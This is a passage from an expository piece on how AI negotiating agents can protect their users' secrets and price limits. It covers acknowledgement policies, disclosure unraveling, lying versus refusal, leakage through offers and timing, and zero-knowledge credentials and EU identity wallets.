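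Winsborough and Li then proved that two kinds of strategy meet the strong definition. One is the eager strategy, because an eager agent never responds to particular requests. Its silence about a credential could mean either that it doesn't have the credential or that it won't show it. But they consider the strategy impractical in many situations, because it sends so much unneeded information.

The other is a family of strategies in which the agents do discuss what they need, by building a shared diagram of questions. When one agent asks about a sensitive attribute, the other adds the question that its own acknowledgement policy requires, and says nothing about the attribute until it gets a satisfactory answer. Each agent also picks its next step by a fixed rule, so the order of its replies can't leak information. The proof shows that an agent can protect its user's secrets and still steer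 the conversation towards relevant credentials.

### What the definition leaves out

The guarantee has limits, and Winsborough and Li state several of them.

- **Correlated attributes.** The renter's membership card for a hydrotherapy pool doesn't prove that she is ill, but it makes illness more likely. One possible remedy is to treat a credential as if it proved everything it suggests, which would make her agent withhold more of them.
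- **Related people.** If an illness runs in families, a counterparty can learn something about the renter by asking her sister's agent. The two sisters can prevent this by using the same policies.
- **Mutual dependence.** The safe strategies can't get past a deadlock like the one over the landlord's licence. Cryptographic methods resolve many deadlocks, but it was still an open question in 2006 whether they could resolve all of them.

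The definition also assumes that the counterparty learns about the user only through the trust negotiation, so the proof doesn't cover a landlord who reads her social media posts or watches how fast her agent raises its offers. The proof is also for programs that exchange a few fixed kinds of message. For the same guarantee to hold for a language model, the model would have to produce the same wording whether or not it knew her diagnosis.

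The definition also assumes that the users it compares have the *same policies*. Alice has no secret of her own to protect, but her refusal protects Bob only if she has adopted the policy.

### People with nothing to hide

Yu and Winslett thought acknowledgement policies were unworkable because people with nothing to hide about an attribute wouldn't bother to write a policy for it, so anyone who had one would look suspicious.

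Winsborough and Li replied that most people have something to hide, even if it isn't the attribute in question. If Alice protects her health information but answers every question about her income, she shows that she only protects what matters to her, and her health policy becomes suspicious. This gives her a reason of her own to protect a few harmless topics. Her simplest option would be to protect every topic that might be sensitive, if she didn't have to write the policies.

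They proposed that whoever defines an attribute should also publish a recommended policy for it. Each attribute's name would include a link to the document that defines it, so Alice's software could use any request about low-income status to find the policy. It could then fetch the policy and apply it without troubling her. To avoid revealing which topics were new to it, the software could fetch the policy for every attribute the counterparty asked about.

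Companies that supply AI agents could now do this more easily, because a company whose agent negotiates for millions of people can make the same refusal the default for all of them.

Yu and Winslett (2003), in *Policy migration for sensitive credentials in trust negotiation*, tried to hide Bob among other people without asking Alice to adopt his policy. They proposed moving a condition from the sensitive credential to a less sensitive one that the deal also requires. Suppose SwampLand asks for a driving licence as well as proof of low income. Bob's software could announce that it shows his driving licence only to nonprofits, and mention no condition for proof of low income. He then looks like someone who is careful with his driving licence.

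*Policy migration* takes little work to manage, but its designers acknowledged its limitations. It needs another credential to move the condition to. Winsborough and Li add that a counterparty watching several negotiations would notice that Bob's condition for his driving licence kept changing, and could work out why. They also note that the method sometimes causes a negotiation to fail when it could have succeeded.

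Irwin and Yu (2005), in *Preventing attribute information leakage in automated trust negotiation*, measured safety by the information the counterparty gains instead of by the messages it receives. They proposed *policy databases* to limit that gain while leaving people free to write their own policies. People who have an attribute contribute their policies to a database anonymously, and people who don't have it use policies drawn at random from that database.

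The refusal formula shows why this can work. Suppose 70% of people with low incomes demand proof that the other side is a nonprofit, and 30% demand proof that it is a government office. If people without low incomes make the two demands at the same rates, the ratio *r*₁/*r*₀ is 1 for each demand, and neither reveals anything about income. People can give different replies, as long as each reply is equally common in both groups. But Alice still has to take part, and keep the policy she draws.

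### When silence looks like bad news

So far we have assumed that Alice is merely too lazy to help, but she may also have a good reason to answer. If a low income would disqualify her from a discount or a flat, she will want to prove that hers is high, and a policy of silence set in advance would prevent her from doing so.

In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who can prove the quality of a product or stay silent, but can't lie. Buyers assume that a silent seller has something to hide, so sellers of good products reveal their quality. Buyers then think even less of the products whose sellers stay silent, so sellers of average products have to reveal theirs too. Economists call this *unraveling*.

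Suppose five people apply for insurance that pays their rent if they are too ill to work. Their expected claims are $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500 a year, and each can prove their figure for free. The insurer breaks even by charging people who prove their figure that amount, and charging those who stay silent the average of their figures.

| Who is silent | Price for silent applicants | Who then gains by revealing |
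|---|---|---|
| All five | $300 | Those at $100 and $200 |
| $300, $400 and $500 | $400 | The one at $300 |
| $400 and $500 | $450 | The one at $400 |
| $500 only | $500 | Nobody |

Everyone except the costliest applicant chooses to reveal, so her silence identifies her even though nobody made her disclose anything. The renter has multiple sclerosis, so she might well be that applicant, and no policy can help her if she adopts it alone. The policy works only if the applicant at $100 follows it too, which would cost him up to $200 a year.

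The result depends on several conditions, and a user can keep a secret when one of them fails.

*Proof is cheap.* If proving the figure takes a medical examination that costs $110, the applicants at $100 and $200 still reveal theirs. The one at $300 would save only $100, so he stays silent. The insurer can't tell the three silent applicants apart, so each pays $400. An applicant who would pay $110 to keep his medical records private behaves like one who has to pay that much for an examination.

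One assumption is that everyone has proof. Suppose instead that half of the applicants at each cost level have none. The insurer then can't tell whether a silent applicant has unfavorable evidence or no evidence. With many applicants, in equal numbers at each level, the price for silent applicants settles at about $343. An applicant with expected claims of $500 can therefore save about $157 by staying silent.

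Healthy tenants rarely have a certificate of good health, but they can say that they are well. If the landlord ignores unproven statements, silence looks no worse than before. If he believes the tenants, perhaps because most people don't lie on an application, silence becomes suspicious even though nobody has proved anything.

Software that has processed thousands of rental applications could learn what a skipped question usually means, while a busy landlord may not wonder why an applicant skipped it.

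*The counterparty is allowed to use the information.* If the law makes an insurer charge everyone the same price, the applicant at $100 has nothing to gain by disclosing. An effective ban on using the information removes the incentive to disclose instead of relying on people to resist it.

Unraveling affects strategic facts too. The renter's mandate lets her agent mention a competing offer if she has one. Suppose that 40% of applicants have another offer, and that three-quarters of those mention it. An applicant who mentions none then has only a 14% chance of having one. The renter has no other offer, so she would do better if no agent mentioned them, but each applicant who has one gains by saying so. A company that supplied agents could ban such remarks for all its users, but this would hurt those who have other offers.

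### Choosing a reply

When the landlord asks whether anyone in the household has a long-term illness, the agent has five kinds of reply to choose from.

| Reply | Example | What the landlord learns |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "She has multiple sclerosis." | The fact |
| Uniform refusal | "I don't discuss any applicant's health." | Nothing, if healthy users' agents say the same |
| Conditional demand | "I discuss health only with the city's accessible-housing scheme." | Nothing, if healthy users' agents set the same condition |
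| Vague answer | "She can meet all the terms of the lease." | Whatever the statement rules out |
| Lie | "No." | Nothing, until he finds out |

The agent should answer requests for facts the landlord needs, such as the renter's name, and for facts that help the renter. Unraveling undermines any other reply to a request for proof of income, because applicants who meet the income requirement will prove it and the landlord will assume that the rest do not.

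A uniform refusal suits facts that no counterparty in this kind of deal should have. If some counterparties need the fact, a conditional demand is better, because those counterparties can still get it. How well either response hides the secret depends on what other people's agents do, so the agent should use its supplier's standard wording if there is one. Even a polite refusal may stand out if it is written specially for the renter, because it may be unlike any other the landlord has seen.

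A vague answer is useful when the landlord needs only part of a fact, but a suspicious landlord may assume the worst case consistent with it. If most applicants gave their exact income, "at least $4,500" would sound like $4,500. The agent can avoid this by using the landlord's own income requirement as the threshold. The figure then depends on the rent, not the applicant's income, and any qualified applicant could give it.

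### Lying and refusing

A lie may hide what a refusal would reveal, since healthy applicants also say "no", but it can also make the user lose a good deal. One early proposal for protecting someone like Bob was that his software should pretend not to have a sensitive credential, and use it only if the other side happened to prove itself without being asked. If the charity asked first, his software would deny that he had a low income, and he would lose his free living will. Winsborough and Li concluded that trust negotiation is of little value if people have to mislead each other, because too many good deals would fail.

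*Lying Versus Refusal for Known Potential Secrets* (2001), by Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti, compares the two methods for databases. It assumes that the person asking questions knows which facts the database might be protecting, but not which of them are true. Under this assumption, each method has its own drawback.

A database that protects secrets by refusing to answer must also withhold some harmless answers. If it refused to say whether someone was ill only when the answer was "yes", each refusal would reveal that the person was ill, so it must also refuse when the answer is "no". An acknowledgement policy places the same requirement on Alice.

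A database that lies can answer every question, but its answers must be consistent. Suppose the renter wants to hide both an illness and a pregnancy, and the landlord already knows that one of them is why she wants a lift. If her agent falsely denies the illness, he concludes that she is pregnant. If it denies both, he knows it is lying. To lie safely, the agent would have had to protect the statement "she is ill or pregnant" from the start, for example by inventing another reason for the lift. An agent that refuses can let him know that she is ill or pregnant and decline to say which. In 2002, Biskup and Bonatti combined lying and refusal, so that a database lies where it can and refuses only when both "yes" and "no" would expose a secret.

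Lying is riskier for a renter's agent than for a database. A landlord may be able to cancel a lease he signed because of a false statement, and the renter may be responsible for what her agent said. Her own actions could also expose the lie. If she later asks for a rail in the bathroom, the landlord will remember that her agent said nobody was ill. She would be in a much better position if the agent had declined to discuss health. "I don't have that information" is also a lie if the agent does have it, although it sounds more like a refusal.

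The law removes some of these choices. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a party to an ordinary contract usually doesn't have to volunteer facts, but a half-truth can count as a misrepresentation. Some transactions also carry specific duties to disclose. American landlords must tell tenants about known lead paint in most homes built before 1978. In the United Kingdom, a consumer buying insurance must take reasonable care to answer the insurer's questions accurately, and a business must also volunteer facts that would affect the insurer's decision. An agent under such a duty can't rely on a uniform refusal and should ask the user whether she wants to disclose the fact or give up the deal.

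Other laws restrict what can be asked. Federal housing rules in the United States generally forbid a landlord to ask whether an applicant has a disability. If the renter asked for the bathroom rail as an adjustment for her disability, the landlord could ask for evidence that she needed it, but not usually for her medical records. A ban on asking protects her better than a right to refuse, because applicants without a disability don't get the chance to say "no". It doesn't help much if the landlord asks anyway and all the other applicants say "no". German labour courts have dealt with this problem in job interviews by allowing a false answer. If an employer unlawfully asks an applicant whether she is pregnant, she may lie, and the employer can't use the lie to cancel her contract.

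## Making offers without exposing the user's limit

An agent can decline every question about its user's limit and still reveal it through the prices it has to name. If the agent calculates those prices from the limit, a counterparty can often work backward from them to the limit.

### Solving for the limit

Many negotiating programs raise their offers on a schedule that runs from an opening offer up to the limit. Let *a* be the opening offer, *L* the limit and *T* the number of rounds after the opening. The offer in round *t* is then

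*o*ₜ = *a* + (*L* − *a*)(*t*/*T*)ᵅ.

The exponent α sets the pace. At α = 1 the agent concedes the same amount each round, and at higher values it holds out and concedes late. A counterparty who knows the schedule can rearrange the formula:

*L* = *a* + (*o*ₜ − *a*)(*T*/*t*)ᵅ.

Suppose an agent buying health insurance opens at $2,600, then raises its offer by equal amounts over four rounds until it reaches its user's limit. If it offers $2,800 in round two, it is halfway to the limit, which must be $3,000. An insurer that knows the agent concedes this way can work out the limit while the offer is still $200 below it.

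A landlord can estimate from the offers how quickly a renter's agent is conceding, but the offers don't reveal her deadline. If the agent opens at $1,400 and adds $75 a week, planning to reach her limit at the deadline, then after two weeks her limit could be $1,700 with two weeks left or $2,000 with six. A landlord who learns that her lease ends on 31 January can tell which, so revealing her deadline may also reveal her limit.

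Some patterns of offers reveal the user's limit even without a deadline. In an example from *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026), Alice's agent offers an insurer $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase is 40% of the first. If the increases keep shrinking at that rate, the remaining ones add up to about $67, so the offers would approach about $3,017, which is close to Alice's limit of $3,000.

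### Timing

Rani lists the number of rounds and the speed of replies as signals, along with the size of the concessions and the shape of their path. The evidence on speed comes from people. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, ran a game in which a seller could make two price offers to a buyer without knowing the buyer's limit. Buyers took longer to reject a good price than a bad one. On average, a buyer with a limit of 60 rejected a price of 40 more slowly than a buyer with a limit of 50 did.

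Sellers who saw buyers' response times on their screens cut the price less after a slow rejection. Buyers who knew that sellers were watching responded faster, but their response times still reflected how good the price was. Sellers who could see the times from the start made little use of them when nothing drew their attention to them.

The same thing happens over much longer periods. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich, 2025) found that people on eBay took hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones. The pattern was half as strong for rejections, the replies in which a bargainer most wants to avoid revealing information.

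If a renter's agent normally answers within a minute but takes an hour whenever the rent approaches $1,700, the landlord can find her limit by watching for the pauses. Software can prevent this by sending every reply after the same delay, which has to be long enough for the agent to consult its user.

### Opponent modelling

Researchers have written programs to make these inferences since about 1997, and call this *opponent modelling*. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues survey the methods in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (2015). Most of the methods that estimate an agent's limit assume that the agent stops conceding near that limit, close to its deadline.

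In the oldest and most popular method, by Zeng and Sycara, a program estimates the other side's limit by listing possible values, giving each a probability based on past negotiations, and updating the probabilities after every offer. Suppose the landlord thinks the renter's limit is equally likely to be $1,600, $1,700 or $1,800. Her agent opened at $1,400 and is halfway through its rounds, so he expects it to offer about $1,500, $1,550 or $1,600, depending on her limit. If it offers $1,550, and offers typically differ from the expected amount by $25, the probability that her limit is $1,700 rises from 33% to 79%.

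Other methods in the survey estimate the limit and the deadline together, or first work out what kind of schedule the other side is using. All of them make strong assumptions about the other side's strategy, and their estimates will be wrong if that agent behaves differently.

Offers can also expose priorities. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, assume that the other side starts with its favourite package and concedes a little at a time. Their program looks for the ranking of issues that best fits the packages offered. If the renter's agent soon gives up the parking space but never the lift, a landlord's program would rank the lift high among the renter's priorities, which is a clue to her health. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes a method that combines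 the offers with what the parties write.

Language models are not yet good at this on their own. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate prices with a simulated counterparty and estimate its hidden limit, urgency and bargaining style as they went. None of the leading models' estimates improved over ten rounds, and some got worse. They then gave the models the correct probabilities, calculated from the offers so far. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best possible play, while revealing the actual values closed all of it.

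A seller's language model may infer little about a buyer's limit from the buyer's offers, but still negotiate better when given a specific estimate of it. The seller can get that estimate by running one of the older programs alongside the model.

### Adding noise to the offers

Rani, who works at Apple, proposes hiding the limit by making the offers partly random, and measures the protection with *differential privacy*. This standard allows a slight change in a secret to change the probability of any observable result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, which makes the two secrets nearly indistinguishable, and about 148 at ε = 5.

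NIST, the American standards agency, describes differential privacy as a way to quantify the risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. Rani applies it to two users with nearby limits, whose agents should produce similar sequences of offers. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It calculates an offer from the concession schedule.
2. It draws a random amount from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's spread is σₜ = σₘₐₓ(1 − *t*/*T*)ᵝ, with β above zero, so the noise shrinks as the deadline approaches.
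3. It adds the random amount to the offer.
4. It *clips* the result, which means raising any offer below a set minimum to that minimum and cutting any offer above the user's limit to the limit.
5. It sends the offer, and continues until the two sides agree or run out of rounds.

Rani tested this on 3,000 simulated negotiations of up to three rounds, with limits between $2,000 and $8,000. Rani used three machine-learning programs to infer each limit: XGBoost and a random forest, which both combine many decision trees, and a neural network. A guess counted as correct if it was within $300 of the true limit, which is 5% of the range. Always guessing the middle of the range would be correct about 10% of the time.

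| Attacker | Correct without noise | Correct with noise | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.7% | 38.5% | 43.2 |
| Random forest | 83.3% | 40.2% | 43.1 |
| Neural network | 83.0% | 32.5% | 50.5 |
| Neural network adapted to the noise | – | 34.1% | – |

The reduction Rani describes as 43–50% is in percentage points. In relative terms, the attackers were right 52–61% less often, but they still did three to four times as well as guessing.

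The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and negotiations took 1.43 times as long. Extra rounds can make a deal less valuable. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which delay reduced the value of a deal. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory, and lost 21–34% of the possible surplus as a result.

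Users also paid more. The final price rose from 89.0% to 90.8% of the limit, which is a loss for a buyer, although Rani uses this ratio to measure success and the paper treats the rise as a slight improvement. A buyer with a $3,000 limit pays $2,724 instead of $2,670, so her gain from a deal falls from $330 to $276. If failed negotiations count as zero, her average gain falls from about $320 to $250. At the highest noise level tested, the attackers' average accuracy dropped to 26.5%, but the price rose to 95.4% of the limit.

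Noise can also make a buyer's offer lower than the one before it. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes a buyer's agent that lowered its offer from $480 to $450 and later returned to $480. According to the paper, such reversals are unusual in human bargaining and weaken the buyer's position by making its willingness to pay look inconsistent.

The noise is therefore worth adding only if a counterparty who inferred the limit would take more than about $70 from this buyer on average. Rani's attackers guessed limits but didn't use them, so the experiment can't show whether a counterparty would take that much. Many of the models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested failed to profit from knowing the other side's limit, but a seller's agent trained to make money did much better.

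### Checking the guarantee

Rani proves that the method satisfies differential privacy, but the proof guarantees very little privacy at the noise levels tested. It gives the privacy loss in round t as εₜ = Δ/σₜ, where Δ is the most that changing the limit can change an offer and σₜ is the noise level. The schedule reduces the noise to zero in the last round, so the loss there is infinite. Rani mentions a theorem that gives a tighter bound on the total loss over several rounds, but it can't make an infinite loss finite. Rani's experiments kept the loss finite by using a minimum noise level of 0.05.

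Even with that minimum, the total ε is at least 28. The paper sets Δ to 1, so the last round adds 1/0.05 = 20. The noise never exceeds 0.25, so the first two rounds add at least 4 each. Since e²⁸ is more than a trillion, the guarantee would allow a sequence of offers to be a trillion times more likely under one limit than under another. Rani acknowledges that the total may be large, and relies on the attackers' results as the practical evidence.

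Clipping causes a more basic problem in the last round, when the scheduled offer is the limit itself. Half of the random amounts are positive and would push the offer past the limit, so the agent cuts those offers back to exactly the limit. Most of the negative amounts are within the margin for a correct guess, because the minimum noise of 0.05 equals that margin, assuming that the paper measures both on the same scale. An observer who took the last-round offer to be the limit would then be right about 84% of the time, as often as the trained attackers were without noise.

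The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the agent clips its offers at a public ceiling above the limit. Rani recommends doing this in real use, although the experiments clipped at the true limit. But with a ceiling well above the limit, about half of the last-round offers would exceed what the user is willing to pay. Noise can't fix this because the schedule always ends by offering the limit.

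The main attackers were also at a disadvantage because they had trained only on negotiations without noise. Rani addresses this with an adapted neural network, which did only 1.6 points better than the original. This is some reassurance, but the neural network was the weakest of the three attackers against the noise, and the other two beat its adapted version without any adaptation.

Finally, the paper assumes an observer who only watches the negotiation, whereas a landlord takes part and can reject every offer until the last round to see the agent's final offer. But real agents may be harder to read than the simulated ones, which all followed the same formula, because a language model's offers may not follow any formula.

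### Offers that don't depend on the limit

A simpler defence is to calculate offers from something other than the limit. The agent can look up what similar flats rent for and bargain within that range. It uses the limit only to check that it never agrees to pay more.

Keeping the user's limit from the language model may also get the user a better price. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers' agents with large budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it was below the budget. The gap between the highest and lowest average price reductions across budgets was nearly 9%. A designer could therefore withhold the limit and have an ordinary program check each deal against it. The check matters most for weaker models. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest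 group never did.

To compare the costs, suppose the renter finds another flat, advertised without a rent. Similar flats go for $1,400 to $1,550. Her limit is still $1,700, and this landlord's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $1,300 to $1,700. He may take the first offer that meets his limit, or he may wait for the agent's last offer.

| Offers | Worthwhile deals lost | Her average monthly gain if he takes the first acceptable offer | Her average monthly gain if he waits |
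|---|---|---|---|
| Up to her limit: $1,400, $1,500, $1,600, $1,700 | None | $150 | $0 |
| Market range: $1,400, $1,450, $1,500, $1,550 | 37.5% | $150 | $94 |
| Two offers: $1,450, $1,550 | 37.5% | $131 | $94 |
| One fixed offer: $1,500 | 50% | $100 | $100 |

**Market prices.** Here, bargaining within the market range earns her as much as conceding to her limit if the landlord is impatient, and much more if he is patient. But she loses more than a third of the deals. Any user whose limit is at least $1,550 would make the same offers, so the offers don't reveal whether hers is $1,550 or $1,700. The protection is weaker for a user whose limit is $1,480, because her agent has to stop at $1,450, and a landlord who knows the schedule can infer that her limit is below $1,500.

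**A fixed target** protects the user's limit only if the agent doesn't calculate the target from that limit. With these numbers, the best single offer for a renter is halfway between $1,300 and her limit, so this renter's agent would offer $1,500. A landlord who knows that the agent calculates offers this way can double $1,500, subtract $1,300 and get her limit, $1,700. The agent also has to stick to any offer it calls final. Konovalov and Krajbich note that a seller in their game could gain from announcing one fixed price only if buyers believed that he wouldn't lower it later.

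Firmness can backfire against a counterparty that responds to concessions. Zhang and colleagues tested simple rules for conceding a fixed share of the remaining distance to the limit with each offer. Conceding 1% closed 92.2% of the possible deals and captured 27% of the surplus, while conceding 30% closed 99.9% and captured 39%.

**Making fewer offers** gives a counterparty less to extrapolate from, but one offer can be enough to expose the limit if it depends on the limit, as the fixed target shows. Offers based on market prices already reveal little about the limit, and making two instead of four costs the renter $19 a month when the landlord is impatient.

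**A common schedule.** A company that supplies agents could have them all make the same offers for similar flats, so that no user stands out by bargaining unusually. But landlords would soon learn where the schedule ends and wait for it, which would cut the user's average gain from $150 to $94. The company could make it harder for landlords to know when to wait by having each agent pick its stopping point at random, without looking at the user's limit. A user who stopped at $1,450 because she couldn't afford more would then look like one whose agent had drawn a low stopping point. However, users with high limits would lose some extra deals when their agents drew low stopping points.

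Economists have studied the extreme case, in which each side can only accept or reject a price that doesn't depend on either side's limit. The landlord then gains nothing by learning the renter's limit, since he can't use it to change the price. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) cites a well-known result that this is the only kind of trading rule under which each side does best by being honest about its limit, whatever the other does.

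That protection reduces the gains from trade. In the earlier example, where the buyer's and seller's values are each spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, a fixed price of $500 loses half of the worthwhile trades and 25% of the possible gains, while the best possible rules lose 44% and 16%.

*The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best fixed price always secures at least 73.8% of the total value. This total includes what the item is worth to a seller who keeps it, and the guarantee for the gains from trading is weaker. The best price secures at least 54% of the possible gains when they equal the item's value to the seller, 36% when they are a tenth of that value, and 26% when they are a hundredth.

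Those are worst cases, and they assume that whoever sets the price knows how buyers' and sellers' limits are distributed. *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade* (2021) shows that if buyers' and sellers' limits follow the same distribution, setting the price at the average limit secures at least 85% of the total value. Setting it at the limit of one randomly chosen person secures 75%. An agent can look up the rents people agreed on but not their limits, so market prices are an imperfect substitute for the average limit or a randomly chosen person's limit.

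### Meeting the same counterparty again

A landlord negotiates with the same tenant at every renewal, and an online shop may deal with the same buyer's agent every week. Baarslag and colleagues report that once an opponent has seen enough of an agent's negotiations, it can exploit the agent if the agent doesn't adapt. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a language model summarises how the opponent has behaved in past negotiations, then plays the opponent's part to test its own moves before making them.

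Adding fresh random noise to each offer protects the user less with each meeting. Suppose the noise has a spread of $300 and the underlying offer stays the same. A counterparty who averages 25 offers will typically miss the underlying offer by only $60. Rani notes that observers can combine evidence across negotiations and that the privacy losses add up. The agent would do better to draw the random amount once for each counterparty and reuse it.

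Acceptances also leak information. The survey describes a method by Saha and Sen in which a seller names one price per negotiation and the buyer can only accept or reject it. The seller tries different prices until he knows which ones the buyer accepts. If the buyer accepts everything up to a fixed limit, six well-chosen prices can narrow the range where that limit could lie from $400 to about $6.

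The agent can prevent this by applying its market ceiling to the prices it accepts as well as the ones it offers. The renter's agent would then turn down $1,600 unless she approved it, even though she would pay $1,700. She would lose some flats she wanted. If she did approve $1,600, the landlord would learn that her limit was at least that high, and no way of making offers can hide this. When the lease comes up for renewal, he will probably start from that figure, so her agent should check market rents again and start from those.

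## Revealing less through proofs and neutral intermediaries

The renter's agent has to name prices, but it doesn't have to send a payslip to pass the landlord's income check. The landlord only needs to know that the renter earns at least $4,500 a month, but a payslip also shows her exact salary and her employer. Cryptographers have found several ways to prove such a fact without revealing the underlying record. A neutral intermediary may be able to help with facts that no bank will certify.

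Early trust negotiation programs sent a credential whole or not at all. *Automated Trust Negotiation Using Cryptographic Credentials* (Li, Li and Winsborough, 2005) combines several newer kinds of credential in a system that also lets the user's policies control how much of each fact the other side learns.

### Showing one field

*Selective disclosure* means showing some fields of a credential and hiding the rest. *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (2026) describes how this works in mobile documents, a standard format for digital driving licences. The issuer computes a short code called a digest from each field and signs the list of digests instead of the fields themselves. The holder sends only the fields she wants to show, and the verifier checks that their digests are on the list.

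The issuer also mixes a random number, or *salt*, into each digest. Without it, a landlord could work out a hidden date of birth by computing the digests of all 36,525 dates in the past century and looking for a match.

With selective disclosure, an agent can show only what the issuer put in a field. If the bank's credential has a field for monthly income, the agent can hide the employer's name but still has to show "$4,800". The bank could add a field that says "at least $4,500", but it can't foresee every landlord's requirement.

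### Proving a statement about a hidden number

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For the income check, the bank would sign a *commitment* to the renter's income, which hides the number but prevents her from changing it later. A common form is

*C* = *g*ˣ*h*ʳ,

where *x* is her income and *r* is a secret random number. The numbers *g* and *h* are public, and the arithmetic is of a kind in which nobody can feasibly work back from a power to its exponent.

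Anyone can divide *C* by *g*⁴⁵⁰⁰ to get a commitment to *x* − 4,500. For the renter, this difference is 300, or 100101100 in binary. Her agent commits to each binary digit separately, then proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together the digits represent the difference. A negative difference has no such binary form, so the landlord can be sure that she earns at least $4,500 without learning how much more.

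Li and colleagues' system lets a user set separate rules for revealing an exact value, a range or a single yes-or-no answer. In their main example, a bookshop offers a discount to computer science students under 21 who leave a phone number. Alice is willing to tell anyone the year she was born, so her software proves that the birth date on her driving licence falls in 1986 without revealing the full date. It sends her student certificate only after the shop has shown a business licence, and her phone number only after the shop has proved that it handles data securely.

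No authority has certified Alice's phone number or the renter's limit. A policy can still protect them, but no proof can verify them.

Sometimes the other side also wants to hide its requirements. In another example, a bank lends to people with a credit score above 680 and an income above $55,000, or a score above 700 and an income above $45,000, but treats these thresholds as a trade secret. Carol wants to know whether she qualifies without revealing her score or income. With *private policy evaluation*, her software and the bank's jointly compute the answer. Both learn whether she qualifies, without Carol seeing the thresholds or the bank seeing her figures.

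### Envelopes that open only for the right recipient

Cryptography can also break a deadlock like the one over the landlord's licence, which shows his home address. He and the renter were each waiting for the other's proof. An *oblivious envelope* is a locked message that the recipient can open only if she has the right credential or attribute. The sender doesn't find out whether she opened it. The two agents could use one as follows:

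1. The renter's agent sends the bank's credential, with her income hidden in a commitment.
2. The landlord's agent checks the bank's signature and puts the licence in an envelope that opens only for an income of at least $4,500.
3. The renter's agent opens the envelope and checks the licence.
4. It then proves that she earns at least $4,500.

If she earned less, the envelope would stay shut and the landlord would keep his address private.

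The simplest envelope opens only if the hidden value *x* equals a chosen value *k*. The landlord's agent picks a secret random number *y*, computes the key *K* = (*C*/*g*ᵏ)ʸ, locks the licence with it and sends the locked licence along with *h*ʸ. If *x* equals *k*, then *C*/*g*ᵏ is *h*ʳ and the key is *h*ʳʸ. The renter's agent knows *r*, so it can compute the key by raising *h*ʸ to the power *r*. If *x* is any other number, the key also includes a factor that her agent can't compute because it depends on the secret *y*. An envelope for "at least $4,500" applies a similar step to the binary digits of the difference between *x* and 4,500.

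In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice and Bob are CIA agents who will identify themselves only to other CIA agents with high enough security clearance. Bob seals his CIA credential in an envelope that only an agent can open, and his clearance level in one that only someone with high clearance can open. Alice opens both, checks the contents and then reveals her own credentials. For Bob to make the first envelope, Alice has to send him the text of her CIA credential without the signature. Anyone could have typed that text, so it doesn't prove she is an agent. With a related method called *hidden credentials*, she doesn't have to send the text if Bob can guess it.

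For the renter's income, the methods compare as follows:

| What her agent uses | What the landlord learns about her income |
|---|---|
| Payslip | $4,800, as well as her employer's name |
| One field of a credential | $4,800 |
| Range proof | Between $4,500 and $5,000 |
| Threshold proof | At least $4,500 |
| Private test | Whether she meets a requirement she can't see |
| Envelope | Nothing from the envelope itself |

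The last row needs its caveat because her behaviour can still reveal the answer. If qualified applicants always continue after receiving the envelope, the landlord can guess that an applicant who stops replying didn't qualify.

### What digital wallets support in 2026

Governments and companies are building *digital identity wallets* for phones to store such credentials. European Union law requires every member state to offer one by 24 December 2026, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 would miss the deadline. A Latvian official has since said that practically no country will meet it, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

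The EU wallet's design includes selective disclosure, with a separate digest for each field. The wallet will hold identity documents at first. The Latvian official's list of documents for it also includes driving licences, education records and disability certificates, but not proof of income. So the renter could eventually use the wallet to prove her disability, which she wants to keep from the landlord, but she may not be able to use it to prove her income.

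Zero-knowledge proofs are less advanced. Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* (2026) lists two European specifications for them. One uses Longfellow, a scheme that can prove on a phone, in under a second, that someone holds a valid document. The software library for the EU's reference wallet offers this as an option, but the reference app doesn't turn it on. Google announced in *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance* that it had released its zero-knowledge code for anyone to use. Engadget's *Google Wallet ID passes will be available in select EU states* reports that Google Wallet has had the technology for age checks since April 2025.

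*Flow 3*, documentation from the company Zetrix for a wallet that AI agents can use, comes closest to the renter's income check. It describes proofs that a number lies within a range. The renter would still need a bank to issue a suitable credential and a landlord to accept it.

The EU wallet also serves partly as an access policy, because businesses have to register the attributes they intend to request and the wallet rejects requests for any others. Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0* reports that the latest technical framework accounts for the fact that a business may need different attributes for different purposes. A letting agency could perhaps register one set for enquiries and a larger one for signing.

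But a business can register to request more data than it needs. *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (Zingg, Kostiainen and colleagues, 2026) predicts that this will happen, because nobody can check what each of possibly hundreds of thousands of websites needs. In the paper's experiment, 1,002 people responded to requests for credentials on simulated websites. About 20% gave their official ID to news sites. About 31% agreed to share medical records with LinkedIn, although almost nobody in a separate survey said they would. Showing participants what experts recommended cut the rate of mistakes from about 15% to 7%.

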